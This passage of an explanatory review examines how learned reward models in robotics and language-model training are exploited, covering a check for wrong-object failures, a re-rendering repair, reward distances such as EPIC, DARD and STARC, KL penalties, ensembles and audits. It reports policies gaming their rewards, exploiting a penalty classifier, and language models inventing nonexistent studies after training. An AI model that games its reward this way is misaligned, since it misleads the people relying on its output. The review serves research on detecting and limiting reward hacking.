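4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the runs they compete with.

The researchers applied the check to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward. In the table, the comparison mean covers all runs for the drawer task but only correct stacks for the stacking task. The re-rendered reward is a repair explained below.

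| Task | Reward | Wrong-object mean | Comparison mean | Flagged | Wrong-object rate before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, first policy | RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer's recommended reward | 0.70 | 0.63 | yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | yes | 17% → 20% |
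| Drawer, first policy | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in favoured position | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in favoured position | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | no | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, two decoy colours | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | no | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, decoy in favoured position | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | no | 20% → 0% |

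The check was right in all nine studies. The learned reward led to more wrong-object failures than the simulator's signal did in every study the check flagged, and in none of the others. The researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training, all except those for the two drawer studies that used Robometer's unmodified success probability.

The drawer results are a fairly easy test. Opening any drawer looks like progress, so most visual reward models would probably score it above average. Someone who always predicted an increase would have been right in four of the five drawer studies. The stacking results are more convincing because the same reward model led to opposite predictions in very similar scenes.

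Stacking also shows that the rule only works if it compares the right behaviours. With the target in the favoured position, wrong stacks had a mean score of 0.52, while all runs averaged 0.34, so the drawer version of the rule would have flagged a reward that turned out to be harmless. To avoid this, an engineer has to know which behaviours replace one another, which may be much harder to tell in a cluttered kitchen than with two cubes.

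The check needs labels for between 120 and 512 runs, compared with the 5,040 runs used in a single round of training. A simulator can label runs automatically, and a person can label a real robot's runs by watching the videos. When the researchers scored videos of the real robot's 120 trials under the starting policy, the wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all trials, so the check would have given the right warning there too.

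The check also requires someone to think of the failure in advance and define it. It can't warn about behaviour that the starting policy never shows, such as full-speed spinning in Reacher.

### Putting the other objects back

In a wrong-object failure, the robot gets a high score by moving something the instruction doesn't name. The repair in *CriticHack* removes that movement from the video. After each run, a program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames that Robometer receives. It returns every unnamed object to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object as they were, and renders the frames again. If the robot wrongly pulled out the upper drawer, the new video shows the robot pulling while the drawer stays still.

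With the new frames, the mean score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Three training runs on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, much like training on the simulator's signal. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded about as often as those trained on plain Robometer.

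Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre, failed in the drawer task. The starting policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, so the rule gave those successes no reward, and training on it reduced successes to 25 out of 512 runs.

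The researchers also tried subtracting the score that a run earned when the instruction named the wrong drawer. The resulting score ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes, as one would expect from a reward model that confuses the two drawers. Starting from the second policy, a small classifier trained on 384 labelled drawer runs raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures, but it needed labels and applied only to that task.

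Re-rendering needs no labels, but it requires a simulator that can restore and redraw every object, so it can't correct the reward for a robot that trains in a real kitchen. A policy trained in simulation can still benefit, as the trials on the real arm showed. Re-rendering also removes the reward for moving other objects without adding a penalty, so a robot may still disturb them while completing the task. It could also cause problems when a task requires moving an object that the instruction doesn't mention. If a robot has to lift a lid before putting an onion in a pot, the new video would show the lid still in place.

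This evidence comes from only two tasks, and only the drawer task was repeated on a real robot. The upper drawer was already partly open, which may have made it unusually easy to pull, and even the best fine-tuned drawer policies failed in most of their runs. Luo and colleagues suggest correcting the reward model with training examples in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. Robometer's training with mismatched instructions was a step in this direction, but it taught the model to distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup, not one drawer from another.

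## Why accuracy and other common measures miss the error

Robometer's AUROC looked respectable on the drawer task because wrong-drawer runs were too rare to lower it much. Held-out accuracy can miss an error for the same reason. Researchers have proposed several other measures, including some that compare the learned reward directly with the true one, but most also depend on the behaviour used to calculate them.

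### Held-out accuracy

Held-out accuracy also counts every wrong pair equally, whatever the size of the mistake. In Reacher, the learned reward gave the spinning policy an average total of 45.0 and the good policy 3.4. If one of the 1,770 test pairs had compared two such runs, the reward model would have been wrong by more than 40 points, but its accuracy would have fallen by less than 0.06 percentage points. Cross-entropy loss depends on the size of the mistake, and the same pair would have raised the average loss by about 0.024. Neither measure reveals the error if the test set contains no runs in which the arm spins.

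In experiments with imperfect labellers, Tien and colleagues found that optimising reward models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behaviour than optimising models with an accuracy of 0.985, which had trained on less data. In a set of 1,770 pairs, these accuracies would correspond to about 9 and 27 mistakes respectively.

Accuracy is still a useful first test, because a low value can reveal overfitting, a network that is too small or a bug in the labels. It is also enough if the reward model only has to rank runs from the same source as the test set.

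### Comparing two reward functions directly

In a simulator, researchers know the true reward and can compare the learned one with it. The obvious method is to average the squared difference between the two over many steps. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* why this is unsatisfactory. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but makes its average squared difference from the original very large. Multiplying the same reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are almost equal numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders.

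Training a policy on the learned reward and measuring its true return avoids this problem, but it is slow, and a poor result may be caused by the training algorithm rather than the reward model. A good result can also hide errors in the reward model. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers place A to B and B to C, and a reward model that ranks C above B but still puts A first. A robot trained on this model goes to A, as it should. If someone later blocks the way to A, the robot goes to C, the user's last choice, instead of B.

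Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed a distance between reward functions that requires no policy training. They called it EPIC, for equivalent-policy invariant comparison. It first removes potential shaping, the kind of difference that never changes which policy is best. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. EPIC replaces it with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

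where E stands for the average over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently from chosen distributions. To see why this works, add the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, and let m be the average of Φ. The four terms then change by

- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),
- γ²m − γΦ(s′),
- Φ(s) − γm, and
- γm − γ²m,

which add up to zero. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore become identical.

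The other step removes differences in scale. EPIC takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of test transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and converts it into the distance

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 if the rewards are equivalent, 0.707 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that such a measure is a pseudometric, meaning it can be 0 for two numerically different functions.

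EPIC worked well on the reward models that Gleave and colleagues trained for a simulated maze, in which a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Two of the models, one trained on scores and one on comparisons, had distances of 0.10 or less from the true reward. Policies trained on them had true returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. Two others, trained on demonstrations, had distances between 0.40 and 0.93, and new policies trained on them had true returns of −27 and −31. The policies trained alongside these two models had true returns of about −5, so EPIC revealed the same kind of fault as relearning without training a new policy.

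### EPIC needs a test distribution

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward, called Mirage, to make their own measure fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. A policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4. Yet its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when measured on the movements of a random policy, and 0.00005 on those of an expert, so in both cases Mirage looked better than any of the learned rewards. Random movements rarely reached the spot, and the expert had no reason to go there. The distance rose to 0.397 on a mixture of the two policies, because the expert's actions took the point around the wall and the random ones made it stray from the goal.

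This dependence also appears in their theorem. They prove that the regret of optimising one reward instead of another is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is a density ratio like the one in the coverage theorem. It limits how many times more often any transition can occur under the best policy for either reward than in the test distribution. Suppose the true reward is always +1 or −1. Regret can then never exceed 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if D is below 1/(8K). K is at least 1, so D has to be below 0.125 even with ideal coverage.

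Gleave and colleagues recommend a test distribution that covers a broad range of plausible behaviour, such as their mixture of an expert and a random policy. Tien and colleagues' labelled runs were such a mixture. The table shows the EPIC distance between several of their reward models and the true reward, calculated once on data from reward learning and once on data from policy training.

| Reward model | Distance on reward-learning data | Distance on policy-training data |
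|---|---|---|
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Feeding, correct labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Three-layer network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Two-layer network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Feeding, food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| Feeding, food visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |

On the reward-learning data, the model trained on noisy labels appears closer to the true reward than the one trained on correct labels, but the order reverses on the policy-training data. These gaps are small, and the averages cover only three seeds with no published spread, so the gaps could be due to chance. The absolute values are more worrying. Even on the policy-training data, a learned reward with a distance of only 0.164 from the true reward, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, still produced a policy that performed badly.

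The comparison of network sizes shows a much larger change. The three-layer network was slightly closer to the true reward on the reward-learning data, but on the policy-training data its distance was 0.707, so its scores were practically uncorrelated with the true reward. Tien and colleagues conclude that the larger network matched the true reward better where it had data and generalised worse elsewhere. They don't specify the task or dataset for these figures. In Reacher and feeding with the largest dataset, moving from two layers to three improved the policy. If the distances come from one of those settings, EPIC ranked the two networks wrongly even on the policy-training data.

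EPIC would have alerted an engineer to the problem with the feeding model whose inputs left out the food. Its EPIC distance on the reward-learning data was 0.684, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.06, while the model with food in its inputs had a distance of 0.165. The first model was already wrong on the labelled runs because food spilled in them and its inputs didn't include the spills. EPIC can detect this kind of error in advance, but on the same data it can't detect an error that occurs only outside the labelled runs.

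The two feeding models with correct labels and full information both have a distance of 0.165 on the reward-learning data, so they are probably the same model. But on the policy-training data, their distances are 0.130 and 0.309. Tien and colleagues don't explain this difference, but the two comparisons may have used data from different policies. If so, the distance for a single reward model can more than double depending on which policy produced the test data.

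### Measures that use the environment's dynamics

EPIC draws the states S and S′ independently, so it evaluates rewards on transitions that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward wasn't trained on anything like this, so its scores for such transitions are arbitrary, and EPIC includes them in the averages it subtracts.

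Their alternative, DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), uses a model of the environment to choose the next states, so it averages over states that the agent could reach, or nearly reach, in a step or two. It still removes shaping. They compared EPIC and DARD in a version of Reacher, on one reward model trained on scores and another trained on comparisons. Policies trained on the first had a return of 82.3, and those trained on the second had 32.8. On a random policy's movements, EPIC ranked the reward models in the wrong order, giving the better one a distance of 0.182 and the worse one 0.165. DARD ranked them correctly both on those movements (0.050 and 0.064) and on an expert's (0.184 and 0.251).

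DARD also has no natural threshold for telling good reward models from bad ones. In these figures, the good model's distance on the expert's movements is almost three times the bad model's distance on random ones. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, because it then mostly picks up noise. This happens when a robot moves in small time steps and its reward is the distance to a goal.

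DARD is more reliable because it evaluates the learned reward close to its training data. This is also a weakness for detecting reward misidentification, because the spinning arm earned its high score far from that data. DARD tries a wide range of actions in each state, but the arm takes many steps to reach full speed, so checking one or two steps ahead from slow movements would probably miss the full-speed spinning. Tien and colleagues suggest using DARD to detect misidentified rewards but did not test this.

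Skalse, Motwani and colleagues propose STARC, a family of distances with stronger guarantees. These distances also ignore changes that move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average reward. In environments with finitely many states and actions, regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For some pair of policies, it is also at least another constant times the distance. EPIC has no such guarantee. Its bound grows with the size of the reward numbers, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same.

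Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC distance. In Reacher, where they could only estimate the STARC distance from samples, the estimates ranked four altered rewards in the expected order, but their sizes meant little. A reward that differed from the true one only by shaping should have had a distance of 0, but its estimate was 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. Sampling also reintroduces the choice of which transitions to use.

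All these distances require the true reward, so for use outside a simulator, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models with each other and trusting those that agree. But models trained on the same narrow data may well make the same mistake.

### Saliency maps and estimates of distribution shift

A saliency map shows how strongly a reward model responds to each input. Tien and colleagues recorded a run of the trained policy and, at every time step, calculated how much the score would change if each input rose slightly. They also plotted how much each input varied during the run.

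This is how they found the small velocity bonus in Reacher, which would have been easy to overlook among 13 inputs. It stood out because the other plot showed an enormous range of velocities, and that plot can only be made from a run in which the arm is already spinning.

In the feeding task, a map made from the labelled runs could have looked entirely correct, because the error appears only behind the mouth, where those runs rarely went. An engineer reading such a map also has to know the correct response, which is feasible for an input called "angular velocity" but much harder for a single pixel in a camera image.

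The same researchers' KL estimates can be computed without the true reward. A high estimate is a reason to doubt the learned scores, but it doesn't show that the policy is bad, because a policy that improves on the labelled runs must also differ from them. The estimate is also unreliable when the policy's runs hardly overlap with the labelled ones, because the classifier used to compute it then separates the two sets perfectly, and the result depends mainly on the classifier's confidence. The calculation requires 50 runs of the optimised policy, so it can explain a failure only after the training run that caused it.

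### Measures in human-robot interaction

Research on human-robot interaction often assumes a simpler reward, a weighted sum of known features such as path length and closeness to people, so the robot only has to learn the weights. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviews how researchers judge the learned weights. Some measure the angle between the learned and true weights, which they call alignment. Others let the robot plan a path with the learned weights and measure that path's true reward.

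Wilde and Alonso-Mora show the weakness of both measures with a vehicle that has to trade path length against jerky steering. The user gives the two features equal weights of 0.5. One estimate has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the other 0.6 and 0.4, so both have an alignment of 0.98. For one destination, the best possible reward is −5.84, and the first estimate leads to −5.92 while the second leads to −6.36. For another destination, the second estimate does better, reaching the best possible reward of −3.39, while the first leads to −3.56.

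Alignment can be close to 1 while the loss in reward is large, because the best path doesn't change smoothly with the weights. A robot passing an obstacle may keep to the same side over a wide range of weights, then switch sides after a tiny change. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the loss in reward has no upper limit in general for any alignment below 1, however close. They also prove that a good result in one setting guarantees nothing about another.

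They then checked how often this matters in three simulated tasks: navigation, driving and serving drinks. Average correlations between alignment and true reward were between 0.41 and 0.45, and some correlations were negative. Average correlations between reward in one setting and reward in another were 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. They drew the estimates at random instead of learning them from a user, so a real learner's estimates might behave differently. Still, these robots had exactly the right features and no distractors, which makes their task easier than that of Tien and colleagues' reward models. Alignment can't be measured for a neural network, because it has no true weights to compare with.

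### Benchmarks for language reward models

Developers of language models often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, with 1,865 prompts on topics such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would be 25% accurate. One part of the benchmark uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and also tests whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

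Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by using each to select the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other test sets. The benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers had a correlation of 0.87. They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, where the relation was much weaker. The lowest-scoring reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. These were built from a different language model than the policy, or trained on different prompts.

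The density ratio helps explain the contrast. Choosing the best of 16 answers makes any given answer at most 16 times as likely as before, so the reward model mostly judges familiar kinds of answers. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit. The two correlations aren't fully comparable, because one comes from a sample of 113 models that includes very poor ones, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint of each training run, so their results would not show a later collapse. They regard a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

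### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Accuracy also treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse what individual errors do during policy gradient training, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models. The policy keeps a number for each output, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. In the simplest version of their model, the logit of output y grows at the rate

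π(y) × (r̂(y) − average learned reward),

where π(y) is the output's current probability. An output that is already common therefore gains much faster than a rare one that is equally good.

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The best output's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the mediocre one's at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast. The policy soon produces little except the mediocre output, and progress nearly stops. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, that output's logit falls slightly and the policy moves straight towards the best output, so the wrong reward trains a good policy faster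 than the true one does.

They sort errors by their effect on training:

| Error in the learned reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy may learn to produce it |
| A common bad output gets a middling score | Harmful, because training can stall there |
| An output has a wrong score below the policy's average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best output |
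| A very rare output has a wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
| A common mediocre output gets a low score | Can be helpful |

The rarity of wrongly scored outputs only delays the harm, as it did under the exponential tilt. The proof by Shang and colleagues guarantees that the policy stays close to one trained on the true reward only if the starting probability of these outputs is exponentially small in the length of training. Making them a hundred times rarer therefore extends the guaranteed safe period by only a fixed amount.

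Middling scores can also cause problems in practice. Shang and colleagues trained a language model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When each instruction earned half a point and one was much easier at the start of training, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. When it was rewarded only for following both, it could learn both. If the two were about equally easy, either reward tended to work.

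They also used the theory to improve the accuracy measure. Their harm-aware version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. To test it, they trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true reward. The harm-aware version usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the results for a single language model can't show which version is better. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help.

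The choice of test examples also seemed to matter. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 examples predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set. Shang and colleagues suspect that rankings contain too little information about the true reward, and that benchmarks often lack the relevant prompts and answers. Their theory covers a single prompt with a fixed list of outputs and exact gradients, so it doesn't describe a robot that discovers a new movement step by step.

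### Testing on behaviour that does not exist yet

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that a sufficiently low test error guarantees a low regret, but how low the error has to be depends on the data. If every possible behaviour makes up at least one in a thousand test runs, an average error of 0.0001 limits the error on any one behaviour to at most 0.1. Without such a minimum, a large error on a rare behaviour can hardly affect the average. The paper also shows that for any fixed test error, some realistic data distribution allows a high regret, and that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

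The most relevant test data would come from the policy that maximises the learned reward. Gleave and colleagues note that their bound is tightest when the test distribution resembles the behaviour of the best policies for both rewards, but that finding these policies is often intractable. An engineer who had them could compare their true returns and would not need the bound.

Researchers can train a policy and test the reward model on the policy's runs, but the result holds only for that policy. In Atari games, some reward models that worked with one agent failed with another.

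## Limiting how far or how confidently the reward is optimised

No test before training can rule out errors in a reward model, so engineers often leave the errors in place and limit the training. The most common limit is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. Other methods restrict which states the policy visits, average several reward models, or check some scores against true judgements during training.

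### When a KL penalty helps

A KL penalty protects best against behaviour that the reward model overrates but the starting policy hardly ever shows, because making rare behaviour common requires a large KL divergence. If one output in a million is bad, making 25% of outputs bad requires a divergence of at least 2.9. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures rose from 14% to 25%, which requires only about 0.04. A penalty strong enough to block that change would also have blocked the rise in successes from 17% to 27%, which requires about 0.03.

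Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models against reward models of similar size, with a KL penalty. They used the average score of two larger reward models as the true reward. The true reward rose and then levelled off, while the learned reward kept rising. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in learned reward had no matching gain in true reward.

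The researchers credit the penalty with preventing a collapse, but the evidence for this is weak. With the standard penalty, the true reward ended between 0 and 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In a single run with a penalty five times weaker, it ended 0.067 below its peak, within the same range.

The KL penalty offered little protection against two faults because the starting policies already had them. After training on one reward model, the policies invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in at least 97% of test questions, compared with 83% and 95% for the two starting policies. After training on the other, they left 67% and 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

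### A penalty the policy could exploit

Tien and colleagues tried to keep their robots' behaviour close to the labelled runs by subtracting a weighted estimate of the KL divergence from the learned reward. The estimate came from the kind of classifier described earlier, trained to tell labelled runs from an optimised policy's runs. The classifier stayed fixed while the new policy trained.

The researchers tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. None helped, and performance was even worse than without the penalty. They concluded that the policy had exploited the classifier as well as the reward model.

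They don't show how, but the form of the penalty suggests a possible explanation. The classifier estimates the logarithm of a density ratio, which is positive for steps typical of the optimised policy and negative for steps typical of the labelled runs. Because this estimate is subtracted from the reward, a policy can earn a bonus with any strange behaviour that the classifier mistakes for labelled data, and a larger weight makes the bonus larger. The classifier was trained on only two kinds of behaviour, so it could easily be wrong about a third. Updating it as the policy trains might help, and Tien and colleagues expect that another form of penalty could work.

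### Heavy-tailed errors

Even an exact KL limit can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when such errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average learned reward while its KL divergence is arbitrarily close to zero.

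Such a policy produces outputs whose learned reward is far too high, but only very rarely. Suppose a fraction 10/t of its outputs have errors of size t or more. These errors add at least 10 to the average learned reward, whatever the value of t. The table shows the KL divergence this takes when the starting probability of such errors is 1/t² (a heavy tail) and when it is exp(−t) (a light tail).

| Error size t | Share of outputs | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
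|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence from the starting policy falls towards zero, because extreme errors are not rare enough for favouring them to add much divergence. In the last row, the policy behaves like the starting policy in 99.999% of its outputs, so its true reward hardly changes unless the remaining outputs are disastrous, even though the learned reward rises a lot. The formula for the exponential tilt also can't be used here, because its normalising constant Z is infinite.

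Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice, and it fails when most of the overrated behaviour is bad, as in the examples with rare bad outputs.

To see which case applies to real reward models, the researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences, and the best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. However, the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. Making the model produce it 1% of the time would take a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

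Heavy-tailed reward errors can't make a KL limit fail if the reward has a maximum value. Robometer's success probability can't exceed 1, yet training on it still made wrong-drawer failures more common. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the usual reason a KL limit fails in robotics.

### Limiting the states a policy visits

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, usually the policy before training. A reward is an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy had. This definition excludes rewards unrelated to the task and policies that improve only modestly on the base policy.

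One example is a simulated motorway on which a few self-driving cars can influence the traffic. In normal driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. But when the policy maximises average speed, the self-driving cars block the slip road, so traffic already on the motorway flows freely while the cars waiting to join are stuck.

Correlation on the base policy's behaviour leads to a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². By the same change of measure as in the theory of reward shift, a new policy can raise the average remainder by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit. It follows that

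true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ²].

With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.63 if χ² is 1 and at least 0.14 if χ² is 4. Above about 5.3, the bound no longer guarantees any true gain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this result and gives the matching training objective, the proxy's return minus σ√(1 − r²) · √χ², where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. A less reliable proxy therefore needs a stronger penalty. An engineer has to estimate r, because calculating it requires the true reward.

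The chi-squared divergence grows faster than the KL divergence when a rare event becomes common. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence stays at about 100 in all three rows of the table, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

Limiting which states a policy visits also catches small changes in its actions that add up over many steps. In the earlier example, 200 random movements of one unit typically carried a spoon about 14 units from its starting point. If each movement is either left or right, a policy that moves right 60% of the time ends about 40 units to the right on average. The KL divergence between the two policies' choices is only 0.02 per step, but they visit very different places.

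Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a language model. In each case, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty lowered the true reward below the base policy's. Penalties on visited states worked better than penalties on actions, which were hard to tune in some tasks. The chi-squared version was less sensitive to the penalty's weight than the KL version and often gave a higher true reward.

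Later work gives less support to the chi-squared version. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) wanted the best available penalty for each of four simulated tasks, including the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. For the pandemic task, they used the best setting that Laidlaw and colleagues had found. For the other three, they used the true reward to choose among KL and chi-squared penalties of various strengths, applied either to visited states or to visited states and actions. The chosen penalty used the KL divergence in all four tasks.

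### When the starting policy is poor

A limit on how far a policy moves restricts rare good behaviour as much as rare bad behaviour. If the starting policy succeeds in 17% of its runs, raising its success rate to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.3. If it succeeds once in a million runs, reaching 90% requires at least 12. A limit of 2 would rule out the second improvement, while a limit of 12 would let an equally rare behaviour that the reward model overrates appear in almost 90% of runs.

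Language models usually begin this stage of training after learning from good examples, so keeping them close to their starting behaviour does little harm. A robot arm trained from scratch begins with random movements, and staying close to those is useless. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tasks, the starting policies were often weak. In the traffic task, for example, the starting policy had learned from only a few driving demonstrations. Even with the penalty that performed best under the true reward, the limited policies did worse than policies trained on a repaired reward. The team also tried limiting distance from the latest policy instead, updating it after each round of reward learning, but this brought no substantial improvement.

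### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores an engineer combines. It limits how confidently the reward is optimised rather than how far. Models that agree on the labelled runs may disagree elsewhere, because their scores there depend partly on chance. Averaging the scores reduces the most extreme ones.

Suppose a grid world has 50 places that no labelled clip shows, and a reward network's errors there are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. Its largest overestimate will be about 2.2 on average. Averaging five such independent networks lowers this to about 1.0. If those 50 places are worthless and the best real behaviour scores 1.5, a policy optimised against the single network will usually go to one of them, while a policy optimised against the average usually won't.

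McKinney and colleagues tested an ensemble of reward networks in a two-room experiment, in which most clips showed the room where the agent was supposed to stay. They trained each of five networks on a different random resample of the clip comparisons, put the scores on a common scale and averaged them. Over 20 seeds, every new policy trained on the average did at least as well as the original policy, which had supplied the clips. With single networks, some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse. The ensemble hardly changed the original policy's performance, so it helped only when new policies were trained from scratch.

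The benefit depends on the errors being independent. If the errors of any two networks have correlation ρ and standard deviation σ, the average of n networks has errors with standard deviation

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0.5, five networks reduce it to 0.77σ, and no number of networks can reduce it below 0.71σ.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of reward models for language models worked better than single reward models, and worked best when their members differed from the start of pretraining instead of only in fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking remained, because all the members made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, its independent errors vanish and the trained policy approaches the policy that is best for the members' shared bias.

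Networks trained on the same data are likely to share any errors that the data causes. Five networks trained on the labelled feeding runs would probably all have given high scores to a spoon behind the patient's head, and their agreement would have made those scores seem correct.

### Checking some answers during training

A few true judgements during training can correct errors that all the reward models share. Wang and colleagues tested such checks, which they call audits, on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. A program picked each answer for checking with probability p. Unchecked answers received their learned reward, while checked answers received their true reward, minus a penalty of F points for every point by which the learned reward exceeded the true one beyond a set tolerance.

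They kept p × F at 1, so that the expected fine was the same for rare and frequent checks. For example, an answer might have a learned reward of 3 and a true reward of 1, with a tolerance of 0.5. The fine then applies to 1.5 points. With p = 0.02 and F = 50, the answer receives 3 if unchecked and 1 − 75 = −74 if checked, or 1.46 on average. With p = 0.2 and F = 5, it receives 3 or −6.5, which averages 1.1. In general, if the overstatement exceeds the tolerance, the average is the true reward plus the tolerance, minus p times the overstatement, so the policy gains nothing from a larger overstatement.

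The table shows how often two language models acting as judges preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the starting policy. Each figure averages two or three training runs.

| Method | Share of answers checked | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0.666 |
| Random checks, F = 50 | 2% | 0.672 |
| Random checks, F = 20 | 5% | 0.709 |
| Random checks, F = 5 | 20% | 0.714 |
| Random checks, no fine | 5% | 0.680 |
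| Targeted checks, F = 20 | 8.2% | 0.731 |
| True reward for every answer | 100% | 0.757 |
| Lower score of two reward models | 0% | 0.614 |
| Penalty on length | 0% | 0.604 |

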